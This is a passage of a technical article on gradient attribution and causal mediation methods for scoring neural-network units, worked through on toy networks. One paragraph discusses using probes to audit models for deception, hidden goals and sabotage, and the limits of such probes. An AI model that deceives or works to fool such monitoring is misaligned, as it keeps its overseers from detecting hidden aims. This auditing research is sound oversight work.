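# Gradient Attribution and Causal Mediation for Internal Concepts in Neural Networks

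## Units, concepts and output scores inside a network

Gradient attribution and causal mediation analysis are two families of methods for working out which internal parts of a neural network produced a particular output. Both give each part a number. Gradient attribution uses calculus to work backward through the network from the output. Causal mediation analysis comes from statistics and epidemiology, where researchers ask how much of a treatment's effect runs through an intermediate variable. In a neural network, researchers change an internal value and measure how the output changes. *The Quest for the Right Mediator* (Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues, 2024) traces the first hints of this kind of intervention to work from 2017 and 2018, and dates its wider popularity to 2020, when Jesse Vig and colleagues used mediation analysis to score single neurons and attention heads.

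A chatbot may refuse a request because of an internal representation of toxicity, or because of something that merely tends to accompany toxicity, such as the mention of a demographic group. On many inputs, both produce the same behaviour. As Mueller and colleagues point out, a refusal based on the representation of toxicity is much more likely to generalise safely, and telling the two apart requires looking inside the network.

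### The forward pass and the residual stream

A neural network is a long arithmetic function whose constants, the weights, come from training. One run of the function from input to output is a forward pass, and the intermediate numbers it produces are activations. Activations vary with the input, while the weights stay fixed. Since software computes every activation explicitly, a researcher can record any of them, or overwrite one during a pass and let the rest of the computation continue from the new value.

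Most current language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each token into a vector, its embedding. From there each token position has a running vector, the residual stream, which passes through the layers one after another. A layer contains two blocks, an attention block and a multi-layer perceptron (MLP). Each block takes the stream as input and adds its result back to the stream. Write h₀ for the embeddings and leave out normalisation, a rescaling of the stream before each block. The first layer then computes

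h₁ = h₀ + Attn₁(h₀) + MLP₁(h₀ + Attn₁(h₀))

and later layers repeat the pattern. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, unroll these equations and get a simple result: at any layer the stream equals the embeddings plus the sum of everything that earlier blocks have added.

An attention block consists of several heads that work in parallel and move information between positions. At each position, a head computes weights over the positions available to it, takes the weighted average of vectors computed from them, and adds a linear transformation of that average to the stream. GPT-2 small, an old and much-studied OpenAI model, has 144 heads. An MLP handles each position separately. It multiplies the stream by a matrix, passes each resulting number through a nonlinear function (in the simplest case, one that turns negative numbers into zero), multiplies by another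 matrix, and adds the result to the stream. The numbers between the two matrices are the block's neurons, and there are typically four times as many neurons as stream dimensions.

Blocks add to the stream rather than overwrite it. In *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) emphasize that information persists in the stream unless a later layer actively deletes it, and that one path runs directly from the embedding to the output, around every layer. So no head or neuron is the only route from input to output. Vaidvanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026) go further in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, saying that the architecture guarantees every unit a bypass, which for an attention head includes the other heads in its layer. If a researcher gives one head the value it takes on a different input, the bypass still carries information from the original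 input, so later layers receive a mixture of information from both inputs.

The residual stream is a sum of block outputs, but the effects of separate units generally do not add up. A vector added at one layer changes the input of every later block, and those blocks respond nonlinearly through their MLPs and normalisation. Their attention layers also draw on other positions. The technical note *How the Residual Stream is (Not) Linear* works through this argument.

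### Output scores, contrast runs and gradients

After the last layer, the transformer multiplies the stream by one more matrix to get a number for each token in its vocabulary. These numbers are called logits, which *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026) describes as unnormalised scores for which token comes next. The softmax function then turns them into probabilities.

Attribution explains a single number, the output score, which is often the difference between two logits. For the prompt "The Colosseum is in", it could be the logit of "Rome" minus the logit of "Paris". In *How to use and interpret activation patching*, Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) trust this measure most when measures disagree. Anything that raises both logits equally, such as a head that favours place names in general, cancels out. The difference is also close to linear in the final residual stream,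 while probabilities are not. Adding 2 to a logit may raise the token's probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on where it started. However, the logit difference also rises when the wrong answer's logit falls, so a change that damages the model can look like an improvement.

Many methods also compare two runs. The clean run is the forward pass on the input under study. The contrast run, often called the corrupted run, is a forward pass on a matched input that differs in some chosen respect. If the clean prompt is "The Colosseum is in", the contrast prompt "The Louvre is in" changes the landmark but keeps the grammar and the kind of question. Heimersheim and Nanda show how much the results depend on the choice of contrast prompt. An Italian version of the Colosseum prompt would pick out the parts of the model that deal with language, while changing "in the city of" to "in the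 country of" would pick out those that determine which attribute the model retrieves. The comparison misses parts that respond identically to both prompts, however much the answer depends on them.

The gradient of the output score with respect to an activation is the rate at which the score changes when that activation changes by a very small amount and everything after it recomputes. If the gradient is 3, raising the activation by 0.01 raises the score by about 0.03. One backward pass computes the gradient for every activation. For a network of plain layers, *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks* (Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues, 2017) writes the gradient as a sum over all paths from the activation to the score, where each path contributes the product of the weights and the slopes of the nonlinear functions along it.

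### Neurons, directions and SAE latents

A unit is any internal quantity that a method can score or a researcher can change. A concept is a property that people can describe, such as toxicity or grammatical number, and that someone takes a unit to represent. Neurons and heads are part of the architecture, but *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes a claim that the model uses some variable as a hypothesis.

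Single neurons are easy to list and alter, which makes them the obvious candidates for carrying concepts, but many are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several things with no apparent connection. Mueller and colleagues give the hypothetical example of a neuron that responds to capitalised words, animal names and one-digit numbers, and so has no sensible label. There are far fewer attention heads than neurons, but each head outputs a whole vector and almost always serves several functions.

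Researchers have therefore turned to directions, which are weighted combinations of an activation vector's coordinates. A direction's value on an input is the projection of the activation vector onto it, and researchers change that value by adding a multiple of the direction to the activations. According to the superposition hypothesis, models represent more features than they have dimensions by giving them nearly perpendicular directions, which makes neurons polysemantic, meaning that each takes part in many features. Barez and colleagues treat this hypothesis as unproven for large language models and note that polysemantic neurons can arise without superposition. They also caution that finding a direction that turns refusals on and off does not show that it is the model's only representation of refusal, or a complete one.

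There are infinitely many directions, so something has to pick out a list. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is an auxiliary network that researchers train on a model's recorded activations to do this. It converts an activation vector a into a long list of numbers, nearly all of them zero on any one input, and rebuilds the vector as a sum:

a ≈ f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + fₙdₙ

Each d is a direction that stays fixed after training, and each f is the strength of that direction on the current input. Training favours accurate reconstruction with few non-zero strengths. Each learned feature, a direction together with its strength, is called an SAE latent. The reconstruction is imperfect, so the latents do not capture all of the original activation. A person or another language model labels the latents after training, and a label may not describe its latent accurately.

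### Sensitivity, share and replacement

The importance of a unit for an output can mean any of three things. Sensitivity is how fast the output score changes as the unit's value changes slightly, and the gradient measures it. Share is the part of the score credited to the unit when the total is divided among units, and this amount is called the unit's relevance. Replacement is what the score would have been if the unit had taken some other, stated value, which researchers find by setting the unit to that value and running the rest of the forward pass.

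Ancona and colleagues use a toy model of two investments to separate slopes from contributions. Capital after ten years is C = 1.05x₁ + 10x₂. If 1,000 goes into the first investment and 10 into the second, C is 1,150. The slope is much higher for the second investment (10 against 1.05), but the first contributes 1,050 of the 1,150. The effect of replacing an investment's value depends on the new value. Removing the first investment lowers C by 1,050, while cutting it from 1,000 to 900 lowers C by 105.

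In a linear model without a constant term, an input's share of the output equals the effect of replacing that input with zero, which is probably one reason people confuse the two. In nonlinear models they can differ. *Investigating the fidelity of explainable artificial intelligence methods* (2022), a study of explanation methods in geoscience, uses the example Y = sin(X₁) + cos(X₂) at the point where both inputs are 0 and Y = 1. The slope is 1 for X₁ and 0 for X₂, so the output is sensitive only to X₁. But sin(0) is 0 and cos(0) is 1, so X₂ receives the whole share. Replacing either input with zero changes nothing, because both are already zero. Replacing X₁ with π/2 raises Y to 2, while replacing X₂ with π/2 lowers it to 0. The study also notes that sensitivity is measured in units of output per unit of input and share in units of output, so comparing their raw values makes no sense. Replacement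 effects are also in units of output, so units alone don't distinguish them from shares.

Gradients can also miss an input's effect where a function is flat. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (2017) gives the example of a function that rises from 0 to 1 and then levels off. The gradient is zero on the level part, even though moving the input there from its starting value raised the output from 0 to 1. *Decomposition of Evidence, Contradiction, and Fragility in Perturbation Responses* (2026) likewise separates gradients, which it lists as measures of local sensitivity, from methods that split a prediction into additive contributions.

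When an auditor checks a model for deception or hidden aims, what a positive result shows depends on which of these questions the method answers. Suppose a probe, a small classifier trained on activations, fires when the model denies having a hidden goal. Such probes can be useful. *Telling FIBS* (2026) presents probes that detect sabotage and unverbalised deception, though it also cites earlier work in which methods with access to a model's internals did not improve an auditing agent's performance. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) borrows a scale from the computer scientist Judea Pearl that runs from association through intervention to counterfactuals. A probe result shows only association, so Barez and colleagues hold that an auditor still needs a targeted intervention to find out whether the detection was a false alarm. The units that respond most selectively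 to a concept may also be the wrong ones to worry about, since *From Correlation to Cause* (2026) found that they are often not the ones with the largest causal effect. A large gradient on a supposed deception unit means that pushing the unit would change the answer, but not necessarily that the unit contributed to the answer the model gave. A small gradient does not rule the unit out either, because the score may have levelled off. The claim that the model would have answered honestly without that unit is about replacement, so an auditor who makes it has to state what the unit's value would have been instead.

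### Two networks to compute by hand

Readers can check every method by hand on two tiny networks. In each, a single input x feeds M, the internal unit under study, and a second quantity B. M and B together determine the output score Y. B represents the bypass, which is everything that reaches the output without going through M. The clean input is x = 1 and the contrast input is x = 0.

In the product network, M = 2x, B = x and Y = M + B + 3MB. In the redundant network, M = B = x and Y = min(1, M + B), so Y never exceeds 1.

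| Network | Run | x | M | B | Y |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Product | clean | 1 | 2 | 1 | 9 |
| Product | contrast | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Redundant | clean | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Redundant | contrast | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The closest published examples to these networks are the AND and OR gates that Heimersheim and Nanda use to explain patching experiments. The product network is closer to an AND gate. Of its clean score of 9, M contributes 2 on its own, B contributes 1, and the other 6 comes from the term 3MB, which is zero unless M and B are both present. Any single number for M therefore depends on how much of that 6 the method credits to M. The redundant network is an OR gate on these inputs because M and B add up to 2 in the clean run, the cap reduces this to 1, and either alone would have been enough to reach 1.

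## How relevance is sent backward to hidden units

Backward methods start from the output score of one forward pass and work back through the network, giving each hidden unit a relevance value. The simplest is gradient times activation, which multiplies a unit's value by the slope of the score at that value. In the clean run of the product network, the slope is 1 + 3B = 4 for M and 1 + 3M = 7 for B, so M gets 4 × 2 = 8 and B gets 7 × 1 = 7. These sum to 15, but the output score is only 9, because the method credits the full 6 from the joint term to both units. In the redundant network, the clean run lies beyond the cap, where both slopes are zero, so both units get zero even though Y is 1.

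These numbers happen to be exactly right as replacement effects. Setting M to zero in the clean run lowers Y by 8 in the product network and by 0 in the redundant one. They are wrong as shares of the score because they don't add up to it. The more elaborate backward methods all produce shares that add up, but they divide the score in different ways and can give the same unit different shares.

### Layer-wise relevance propagation

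Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which Bach and colleagues introduced in 2015 to explain image classifiers, passes back the score itself instead of its slope. Suppose neuron j takes inputs from neurons i in the layer below. Each input contributes zᵢⱼ = aᵢwᵢⱼ, its activation times a weight, and the contributions add up to zⱼ. If neuron j has relevance Rⱼ, input i receives

Rᵢ←ⱼ = (zᵢⱼ / zⱼ) Rⱼ

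and the relevance of neuron i is the sum of what it receives from all the neurons it feeds. The procedure sets the relevance of the output equal to the output score, applies the rule to the last layer, and repeats it one layer at a time down to the input. The fractions for each neuron add up to 1, so the total stays the same in every layer, a property known as conservation. It lets a researcher read a relevance of 2 in any hidden layer as 2 points of the output score. If a neuron also has a constant term (a bias), the bias takes a share like any other input.

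Many nonlinear functions in a network take a single number as input. *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (2025) sets out the identity rule, which passes all of such a function's relevance to its input, since there is only one. In the redundant network, this rule passes the cap's relevance of 1 to the sum M + B = 2, and that relevance is then split equally between M and B. LRP therefore gives each unit 0.5, whereas gradient times activation gave each 0.

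*Interpreting the Predictions of Complex ML Models by Layer-wise Relevance Propagation* (Samek, Montavon and colleagues, 2016) compares LRP with sensitivity analysis on a photograph of a scooter. LRP highlights the scooter, while gradients also highlight the empty street, where scooter-like shapes would raise the score.

The basic rule becomes unstable when positive and negative contributions nearly cancel. Contributions of 5 and −4.9 add up to 0.1, so a neuron with relevance 1 would send 50 to one input and −49 to the other. The epsilon rule adds a small number ε to the denominator, with the same sign as zⱼ, which keeps the fractions from becoming very large but loses a little relevance. The gamma rule, which Montavon and colleagues proposed in 2019, multiplies positive weights by 1 + γ before computing the fractions, so that positive contributions dominate. The alpha-beta rule distributes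 α times the relevance among the positive contributions and −β times the relevance among the negative ones, with α − β = 1 to keep the total fixed.

The table applies each rule to one neuron that has a relevance of 1 and two inputs, which contribute 5 and −4.

| Rule | Input contributing 5 | Input contributing −4 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | 5 | −4 | 1 |
| Epsilon, ε = 0.25 | 4 | −3.2 | 0.8 |
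| Gamma, γ = 1 | 1.67 | −0.67 | 1 |
| Alpha-beta, α = 2, β = 1 | 2 | −1 | 1 |
| Alpha-beta, α = 1, β = 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

Four of the five rows conserve the total exactly, yet the first input's score ranges from 1 to 5, and the last row shows no evidence against the output. Conservation alone therefore doesn't determine how much relevance a unit deserves. Samek and colleagues favoured α = 2 and β = 1 partly because the resulting heatmaps were "nice-looking and sharp", and they acknowledge that no single rule works equally well for all models and datasets.

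The backward pass assigns relevance to hidden neurons on its way to the input, so scoring them takes no extra computation. *Analyzing Multi-Head Self-Attention* (2019) scored attention heads by stopping the backward pass at the layer that contained them.

### Rules for attention and normalisation

Transformers contain two operations that the basic rule handles badly. An attention head multiplies its attention weights by value vectors, and both depend on the input. Normalisation divides a vector by a measure of its size. In *XAI for Transformers*, Ali, Schnake and colleagues (2022) identified these operations as the main reasons gradient-based explanations of transformers were unreliable.

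Normalisation divides a vector by its size, so doubling the vector leaves the result unchanged. Gradient times activation, summed over the vector, is therefore close to zero, and with typical settings more than 99% of the relevance disappears at every normalisation step. Ali and colleagues avoid this loss by freezing the size (treating it as a constant). Normalisation then only rescales the vector, and each coordinate keeps its relevance. They also freeze the attention weights, so that all of a head's relevance goes to the value vectors.

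*AttnLRP* (Achtibat, Vakilzadeh Hatefi and colleagues, 2024) keeps the frozen normalisation but lets relevance reach the attention weights. Its rule divides a product's relevance equally among its factors. The rule follows from the Shapley value, a formula from game theory that averages what each factor adds over all the orders in which the factors could be introduced, with all factors starting at zero. Half of a head's relevance therefore goes to the values and half to the attention weights. The second half then continues back through the softmax under a separate rule.

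In the product network, M contributes 2 alone, B contributes 1 alone, and their joint term contributes 6. The equal-split rule gives each unit half of the joint term, for totals of 5 for M and 4 for B. If B in the joint term were an attention weight and the researcher froze it, M would get all 6, for totals of 8 for M and 1 for B. Both pairs of totals add up to 9, and which is better depends on how one thinks about interactions between units.

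The choice of rule greatly affects results on real models. Achtibat and colleagues replaced input tokens once from most to least relevant and once in reverse, then measured the area between the two curves of the model's confidence. On next-word prediction with LLaMa 2-7b, AttnLRP scored 10.93, LRP with frozen attention 7.85, and gradient times input 0.18, while a random order scored about zero. On a question-answering task with Mixtral 8x7b, the most relevant token belonged to the correct answer 96% of the time under AttnLRP and 50% under frozen attention. In an image transformer, the rule for ordinary linear layers mattered more. Replacing epsilon with gamma raised the score of LRP with frozen attention from 2.53 to 6.06, close to AttnLRP's 6.19.

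These experiments tested scores for input tokens and image patches, so they support the hidden-unit scores only indirectly. The evidence for hidden units in *AttnLRP* is a set of examples from the small language model Phi-1.5. In one, the model completed the prompt "The ice bear lives in the" with "Arctic", and the relevance scores highlighted a neuron in layer 17 that responds to text about cold. The researchers switched that neuron off and strongly amplified another neuron associated with sweets. The model then placed ice bears in a candy store. This shows that changing these neurons can steer the output, but because both were changed at once, it does not measure how much the cold neuron contributed to "Arctic".

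Transformer versions of LRP have also proved incomplete. According to *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models*, early implementations did not redistribute relevance through the MLP blocks. *Revisiting LRP* identifies another gap, the omission of token position encoding, which breaks conservation. A later method, RelP, uses relevance rules to estimate the effects of patching.

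### Following one hidden channel

An ordinary LRP heatmap adds together the contributions of every hidden unit, so it shows where the relevant input lies but not what the network detected there. *From Attribution Maps to Human-Understandable Explanations through Concept Relevance Propagation* (Achtibat, Dreyer and colleagues, 2022) introduces a method, CRP, that separates these contributions. CRP runs LRP down to a chosen hidden layer, sets the relevance of all but one channel there to zero, and then continues to the input. In an image network, a channel is the set of neurons that apply the same learned filter at different places. CRP multiplies each message Rᵢ←ⱼ by 1 if neuron j belongs to the chosen channel and by 0 otherwise. In the product network under the equal-split rule, a pass restricted to M sends 5 to the input x, and a pass restricted to B sends the remaining 4.

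To find out what a channel represents, researchers usually collect the images that activate it most. CRP instead uses the images on which the channel has the most relevance for a given output, because a channel can respond strongly without contributing to that output. In one image classifier, four channels all responded to buttons or keys. For the output "remote control", channels for round buttons received positive relevance, while one for keyboard layouts received negative relevance. For "laptop", the signs were almost reversed. A channel's relevance is therefore specific to an output score, and the same channel can be evidence for one output and against another. CRP works with the network's existing channels, whereas TCAV takes gradients along a direction that researchers have fitted to a named concept.

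In another experiment, CRP traced part of the prediction "safe" to a watermark on the photograph. The most relevant channels in that region responded to white strokes in written characters. The researchers set the 20 most relevant channels to zero, one after another, and recorded the classifier's confidence. The channels contributed to the prediction but were not decisive, so the network evidently used other features as well to recognise a safe. One of the channels also detected a puma's whiskers and the threads of a spider's web, so removing it altogether could damage legitimate predictions.

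A user study compared CRP with four other methods. For each method, 25 participants used its explanations to judge whether a black border around an image had influenced the classifier. With CRP, they were right in 89% of the cases where it had and 73% of those where it had not. With integrated gradients, they were right in 54% and 50%, hardly better than guessing, yet this group reported the highest confidence, so how convincing people find a heatmap is poor evidence of its accuracy.

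### Integrated gradients and conductance

Integrated gradients adds up slopes along a route from a contrast input, called the baseline in this literature, to the clean input. For an input xᵢ with baseline value xᵢ′, the score is

IGᵢ = (xᵢ − xᵢ′) ∫₀¹ ∂Y/∂xᵢ dα

where the computer evaluates the slope at each point x′ + α(x − x′) on the straight line between the two inputs. The scores add up to the difference in Y between the clean run and the contrast run, a property called completeness. Since the integral includes slopes from before the function levelled off, saturation no longer hides an input that mattered. In practice a program replaces the integral with a sum over 20 to 300 points.

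Dhamdhere, Sundararajan and Yan (2018), in *How Important Is a Neuron?*, extended the method to hidden units. Conductance measures how much of the attribution flows through one neuron. For a unit M,

Cond(M) = Σᵢ (xᵢ − xᵢ′) ∫₀¹ (∂Y/∂M)(∂M/∂xᵢ) dα

The first slope is how fast the score changes with M, and the second is how fast M changes with each input. The conductances of all units in a layer again add up to the difference in Y between the two runs.

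Dhamdhere and colleagues found conductance slow to compute because it needed several extra gradient operations. Shrikumar, Su and Kundaje (2018), in *Computationally Efficient Measures of Internal Neuron Importance*, removed the need for them with the chain rule. Along the line from baseline to input, xᵢ − xᵢ′ is the rate at which xᵢ changes with α. Multiplying it by ∂M/∂xᵢ and summing over the inputs gives the rate at which M itself changes, so the formula shrinks to

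Cond(M) = ∫₀¹ (∂Y/∂M)(dM/dα) dα

This is a path version of integrated gradients, applied to the hidden layer instead of the input. As the input moves in a straight line, the hidden layer follows the curve the network produces from it. A program can approximate the integral by moving the input in small steps, multiplying each step's change in M by the slope of the score, and adding up the results.

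As x moves from 0 to 1 in the product network, M = 2α and B = α. The output's slope with respect to M is 1 + 3α, and M changes at rate 2, so M's conductance is the integral of 2(1 + 3α) from 0 to 1, which is 5. The slope with respect to B is 1 + 6α, and B changes at rate 1, so B's conductance is 4. In the redundant network, both slopes are 1 until α reaches 0.5 and zero after that, so each unit's conductance is 0.5.

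Conductance and the equal-split rule agree on the product network only because M and B grow in step. Suppose M were 2x² instead of 2x. At x = 0 and x = 1, M, B and Y would have the same values as before, and removing M from the clean run would still lower the output by 8 points. But M would grow mostly late in the path, when B is already large, so conductance would assign 6 points to M and 3 to B, while the equal-split rule would still assign 5 and 4. A unit's conductance thus depends on runs at intermediate points on the path between the contrast and clean inputs, and the model may never receive such intermediate inputs in use.

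Dhamdhere and colleagues tested conductance on 100 photographs with an image classifier. They switched off highly scored filters one at a time and compared the drop in the output score with each filter's importance. The correlation was 0.79 for conductance, 0.92 for gradient times activation and 0.07 for activation alone. They point out that this test favours gradient times activation, because switching off a single filter resembles taking a gradient in one large step. Conductance did better when they trained small classifiers on only the most important filters for each class. With five filters, average accuracy was 69% for conductance and 57% for gradient times activation.

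In a digit classifier, Shrikumar and colleagues reset the 10% of a layer's neurons that differed most from their baseline values, and compared the change in the output with the sum of those neurons' scores. In the first layer, the average error was about 458 for conductance and 457 for a single gradient multiplied by the change in activation. Integrating along the path therefore did not reduce the error, although they warn against expecting the same elsewhere. DeepLIFT, an older method that compares activations with a baseline and needs no integral, had an error of 422 and ran roughly 37 times faster than conductance computed with ten steps. Completeness guarantees that scores add up correctly only across a whole layer, so it does not cover experiments that change part of one.

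### Attribution graphs

LRP and conductance score each unit against the final output. An attribution graph also describes how units affect one another. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) builds such a graph for a single prompt from the features of a cross-layer transcoder. The transcoder is related to the sparse autoencoder and is trained to approximate the MLPs' outputs. Each feature reads the residual stream at one layer and can write to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. A feature is active only if its input exceeds a threshold, and few features are active on any one token.

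Replacing the MLPs with the transcoder gives the replacement model, which is an imperfect copy of the original. For an 18-layer research model, the best transcoder had 10 million features, and the replacement model's most likely next word matched the original's on half of the test prompts. To explain one prompt, Ameisen and colleagues therefore build a local replacement model. They add back the difference between each MLP's true output and the transcoder's output, and they freeze the attention patterns and normalisation denominators at their values from the original run. The local model is built to reproduce the original output exactly on that prompt, so the match is not evidence that the two models work in the same way.

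Freezing leaves the input to each feature as a weighted sum of the earlier features' activations. The edge from a source feature s to a target feature t is

A(s→t) = aₛ wₛₜ

where aₛ is the source's activation and wₛₜ adds up the effects of all direct routes between them, through the residual stream and the frozen attention heads. If the source has activation 2 and each unit of it adds 0.5 to the target's input, the edge is 1. All the edges into a feature add up to its input, so here completeness holds at each step along the way. Effects that pass through other features show up as longer paths. One backward pass for each target gives all the edges into it.

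The added corrections appear as error nodes, which have outgoing edges but no incoming ones, so a chain of explanation stops when it reaches one. In one case, Claude 3.5 Haiku, an Anthropic model from 2024, refused a request for malware written in scrambled spelling. Almost all of the graph above the scrambled words consisted of error nodes, and the researchers could not trace the refusal to its origin.

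Frozen attention leaves a second gap, because a graph can include what a head moved from one token to another but not why the head attended to the source token. When asked a multiple-choice question about when the Second World War ended, the model answered "B". The graph traced this answer to the letter B in the list of options but left out the important step of how the model identified 1945 as the right answer. In the product network, this is like freezing B in the joint term, which assigns all of the 6 to M.

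Even a short prompt can produce a graph with millions of edges, so the researchers rank nodes by their total influence on the output over all paths and discard the weakest. This typically cuts the number of nodes tenfold and reduces the behaviour explained by 20%. The ranking uses the absolute sizes of edges, so it shows how strongly a feature is connected to the output but not whether the feature raises or lowers it.

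Ameisen and colleagues treat the graph as a set of hypotheses and test them by changing features in the original model. For the sum 36 + 59, the graph showed one path that handled the last digits and another that handled the rough size of the result. When the researchers reversed the sign of the features for "ends in 6", Haiku answered 98 instead of 95. The tens digit stayed the same, and the last digit was the one that 9 + 9 would produce. Reversing the sign of the features for "ends in 9" gave 91, but by the same logic the answer should have been 92.

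Across many features, a graph's estimate of one feature's influence on another had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the measured effect of removing the first. One layer after a change, the local model's response had a direction close to that of the original model's, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8, but the errors grew considerably over later layers. The case studies also used lenient tests. The researchers usually changed groups of features together, kept attention frozen, and chose the range of layers with the largest effect. Success in these tests is therefore better evidence for the broad outline of a path than for the size of any one edge.

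Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) announced free software for the method and said the graphs "(partially) reveal" a model's steps. The library, circuit-tracer, also lets users set features to chosen values and see how the output changes. Researchers from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and three other organisations have published replications and extensions on Neuronpedia.

### When an intervention changes which features are active

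An attribution graph contains only the features that were active on the original prompt, but an intervention can switch others on. *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin* (Li, 2026) studies this problem in TopK sparse autoencoders, which keep the k features with the highest scores at each token and set the rest to zero. Suppose k is 2 and three features score 5.0, 4.0 and 3.9. If an intervention raises the third feature's score by 0.2, its activation jumps from zero to 4.1 and the second feature's drops from 4.0 to zero. A standard graph, which keeps the original selection, predicts no change in either.

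Such switches are common. In five public pairs of TopK autoencoders for small language models, removing one feature changed the selection at the next layer in 74% to 89% of cases. Li's remedy, the margin graph, adds the predicted change to the score of every feature, active or not, and then selects the top k again. On one pair for the model Pythia-70M, this reduced the typical error in the predicted feature strengths from 0.739 to 0.121, where 0 is a perfect prediction and 1 is the result of predicting no change. The standard graph was already fairly accurate in a pair that kept every positive score, with an error of 0.075, so most of the error seems to come from the cutoff.

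The margin graph better predicts which features an intervention will switch on or off, but on this task it was worse than the standard graph at predicting the model's output. Li wrote the predicted feature strengths back into the model and measured its preference for the verb form that agreed with the subject. The average error in the predicted change in logits was 0.285 for the margin graph, 0.146 for the standard graph and 0.237 for a prediction of no change. When features enter and leave the selection, the autoencoder's reconstruction changes by more than the model's own activation does. In the real model, an opposite change in the reconstruction error cancels the excess, but the test held that error fixed. Anyone who needs only the new feature strengths can usually run the model again, which took 2.9 milliseconds for 48 interventions on a data-centre chip, compared with 10.3 milliseconds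 for the margin graph.

### Choices of rule, baseline and path

A hidden neuron's relevance score is exact only once someone has chosen the propagation rule. In the same product network, M's share is 5 under equal splitting and 8 with B frozen. The developers of LXT, the software library for AttnLRP, write of hidden neurons that "we know exactly how important each neuron is", but this holds only for a given rule.

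Supporters of LRP reply that the rules have a mathematical basis, called deep Taylor decomposition. It approximates each neuron by a straight line around a reference point and uses the slope of that line to assign relevance to each input. Samek and colleagues derive the alpha-beta rule with α = 1 and β = 0 by choosing a reference point at which the positive contributions are reduced until the neuron is barely active. But the reference point is also a choice. *AttnLRP* uses zero for normalisation and the actual activation for the softmax, because other choices lose relevance or become unstable. These are reasonable engineering grounds, and the token-removal tests suggest that the rules rank tokens well, but they don't single out one correct share of relevance for a hidden unit.

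Conductance doesn't require a rule for each layer, but it does require a baseline. With x = 0 as the baseline, each unit in the redundant network gets 0.5. With x = 0.5, M + B already equals 1 in the contrast run, so Y doesn't change along the path and both units get 0. Either result may be useful, as long as the researcher states the baseline. Image researchers often use a black image as the baseline, so black pixels always score zero, even when they identify a blackbird.

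The 2017 paper that introduced integrated gradients defended the method by claiming that only path methods satisfy a short list of desirable properties, including completeness. Lundstrom, Huang and Razaviyayn (2022), in *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method*, showed that this claim is false as stated. The original argument relied on a theorem about sharing costs, which assumes that greater demand never lowers the total cost, a restriction that doesn't apply to neural networks. Lundstrom and colleagues recover a uniqueness result by also requiring that inputs which can only raise the output never receive negative scores. This result still allows averages over many different paths, so it narrows the set of methods but doesn't select a single one.

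### Randomised weights

If a score reflects what a network has learned, it should change when that learning is destroyed. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo and colleagues (2018) replaced the weights of image classifiers with random numbers, layer by layer from the output down, and compared the heatmaps before and after. The heatmaps from plain gradients changed, but guided backpropagation, which discards negative values during the backward pass, produced nearly the same heatmaps even when the upper layers were random.

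In *When Explanations Lie*, Sixt, Granz and Landgraf (2020) explained why this happens and found the same fault in several LRP rules. A rule that passes back only positive contributions multiplies a series of matrices without negative entries. As the series grows, the product approaches a rank-one matrix, which turns every vector into a multiple of the same vector. The pattern of relevance in the lower layers therefore hardly depends on which output it started from or on the weights in the upper layers. Of the methods they tested that alter the backward pass, only DeepLIFT avoided this fault. The argument implies that the fault is more likely to affect scores for hidden units far below the output than for those just beneath it.

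The epsilon rule avoids this problem. Ancona and colleagues proved that it gives the same result as gradient times activation when ε is negligible and the network's only nonlinearity sets negative numbers to zero. In such a network, the backward pass keeps the negative weights and the scores still depend on the upper layers, but they also inherit the noise of plain gradients. The gamma rule falls between the epsilon rule and the rules that failed, and a large γ brings it close to the latter.

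Binder and colleagues (2023), several of whom helped to develop LRP, replied in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*. They pointed out that randomising the upper layers leaves the activations below them unchanged, and that a channel with a large activation will probably contribute strongly to the randomised network's output too. The heatmaps from before and after randomisation should therefore be somewhat similar. They also showed that uninformative, noisy heatmaps score well on the test. The reply makes a convincing case against using the test to rank methods. It is a weaker defence of a rule whose scores ignore the output they are meant to explain, because the rank-one argument does not depend on how anyone compares heatmaps.

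### What the impossibility theorems cover

In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, Bilodeau and colleagues (2024) studied attribution methods that are complete and linear, such as integrated gradients. A method is linear if its scores for a weighted sum of models are the same weighted sum of the models' scores. They proved that, for model classes as flexible as neural networks, inferring how the output responds to changes near the input from these scores alone can be no better than random guessing.

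The difficulty appears even in a network with a single hidden unit, M. Suppose M is 0 in the contrast run and 1 in the clean run. In one network the output is Y = M, and in another it is Y = min(1, 2M). Y goes from 0 to 1 in both, so any complete method must give M a score of 1. Yet lowering M from 1 to 0.5 halves the output of the first network and has no effect on the second.

The theorems concern input features, but the same reasoning applies to hidden layers when a method treats the layer's activations as inputs to the rest of the network. Conductance does this, and it is complete and linear once the path through the layer is fixed. The theorems do not cover the gamma and alpha-beta rules because those rules are not linear, but this does not guarantee that the rules are reliable. Edges in an attribution graph are a special case because the frozen model is linear between one feature and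 the next one's input, so an edge correctly predicts the effect of small changes there. The prediction can fail at the thresholds and wherever the original model would have changed its attention.

The theorems describe what can happen somewhere in a large class of models, but trained networks may be better behaved. Correlations such as the 0.79 for conductance and the 0.72 for attribution graphs are evidence that scores often track the effects of interventions. The theorems also don't limit someone who can run the model again. Bilodeau and colleagues recommend stating the question precisely and then evaluating the model repeatedly to answer it. This takes little compute for GPT-2 small's 144 attention heads, but a transcoder has millions of features, so researchers still need a quick score to decide which ones to test.

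## Direct and indirect effects in epidemiology

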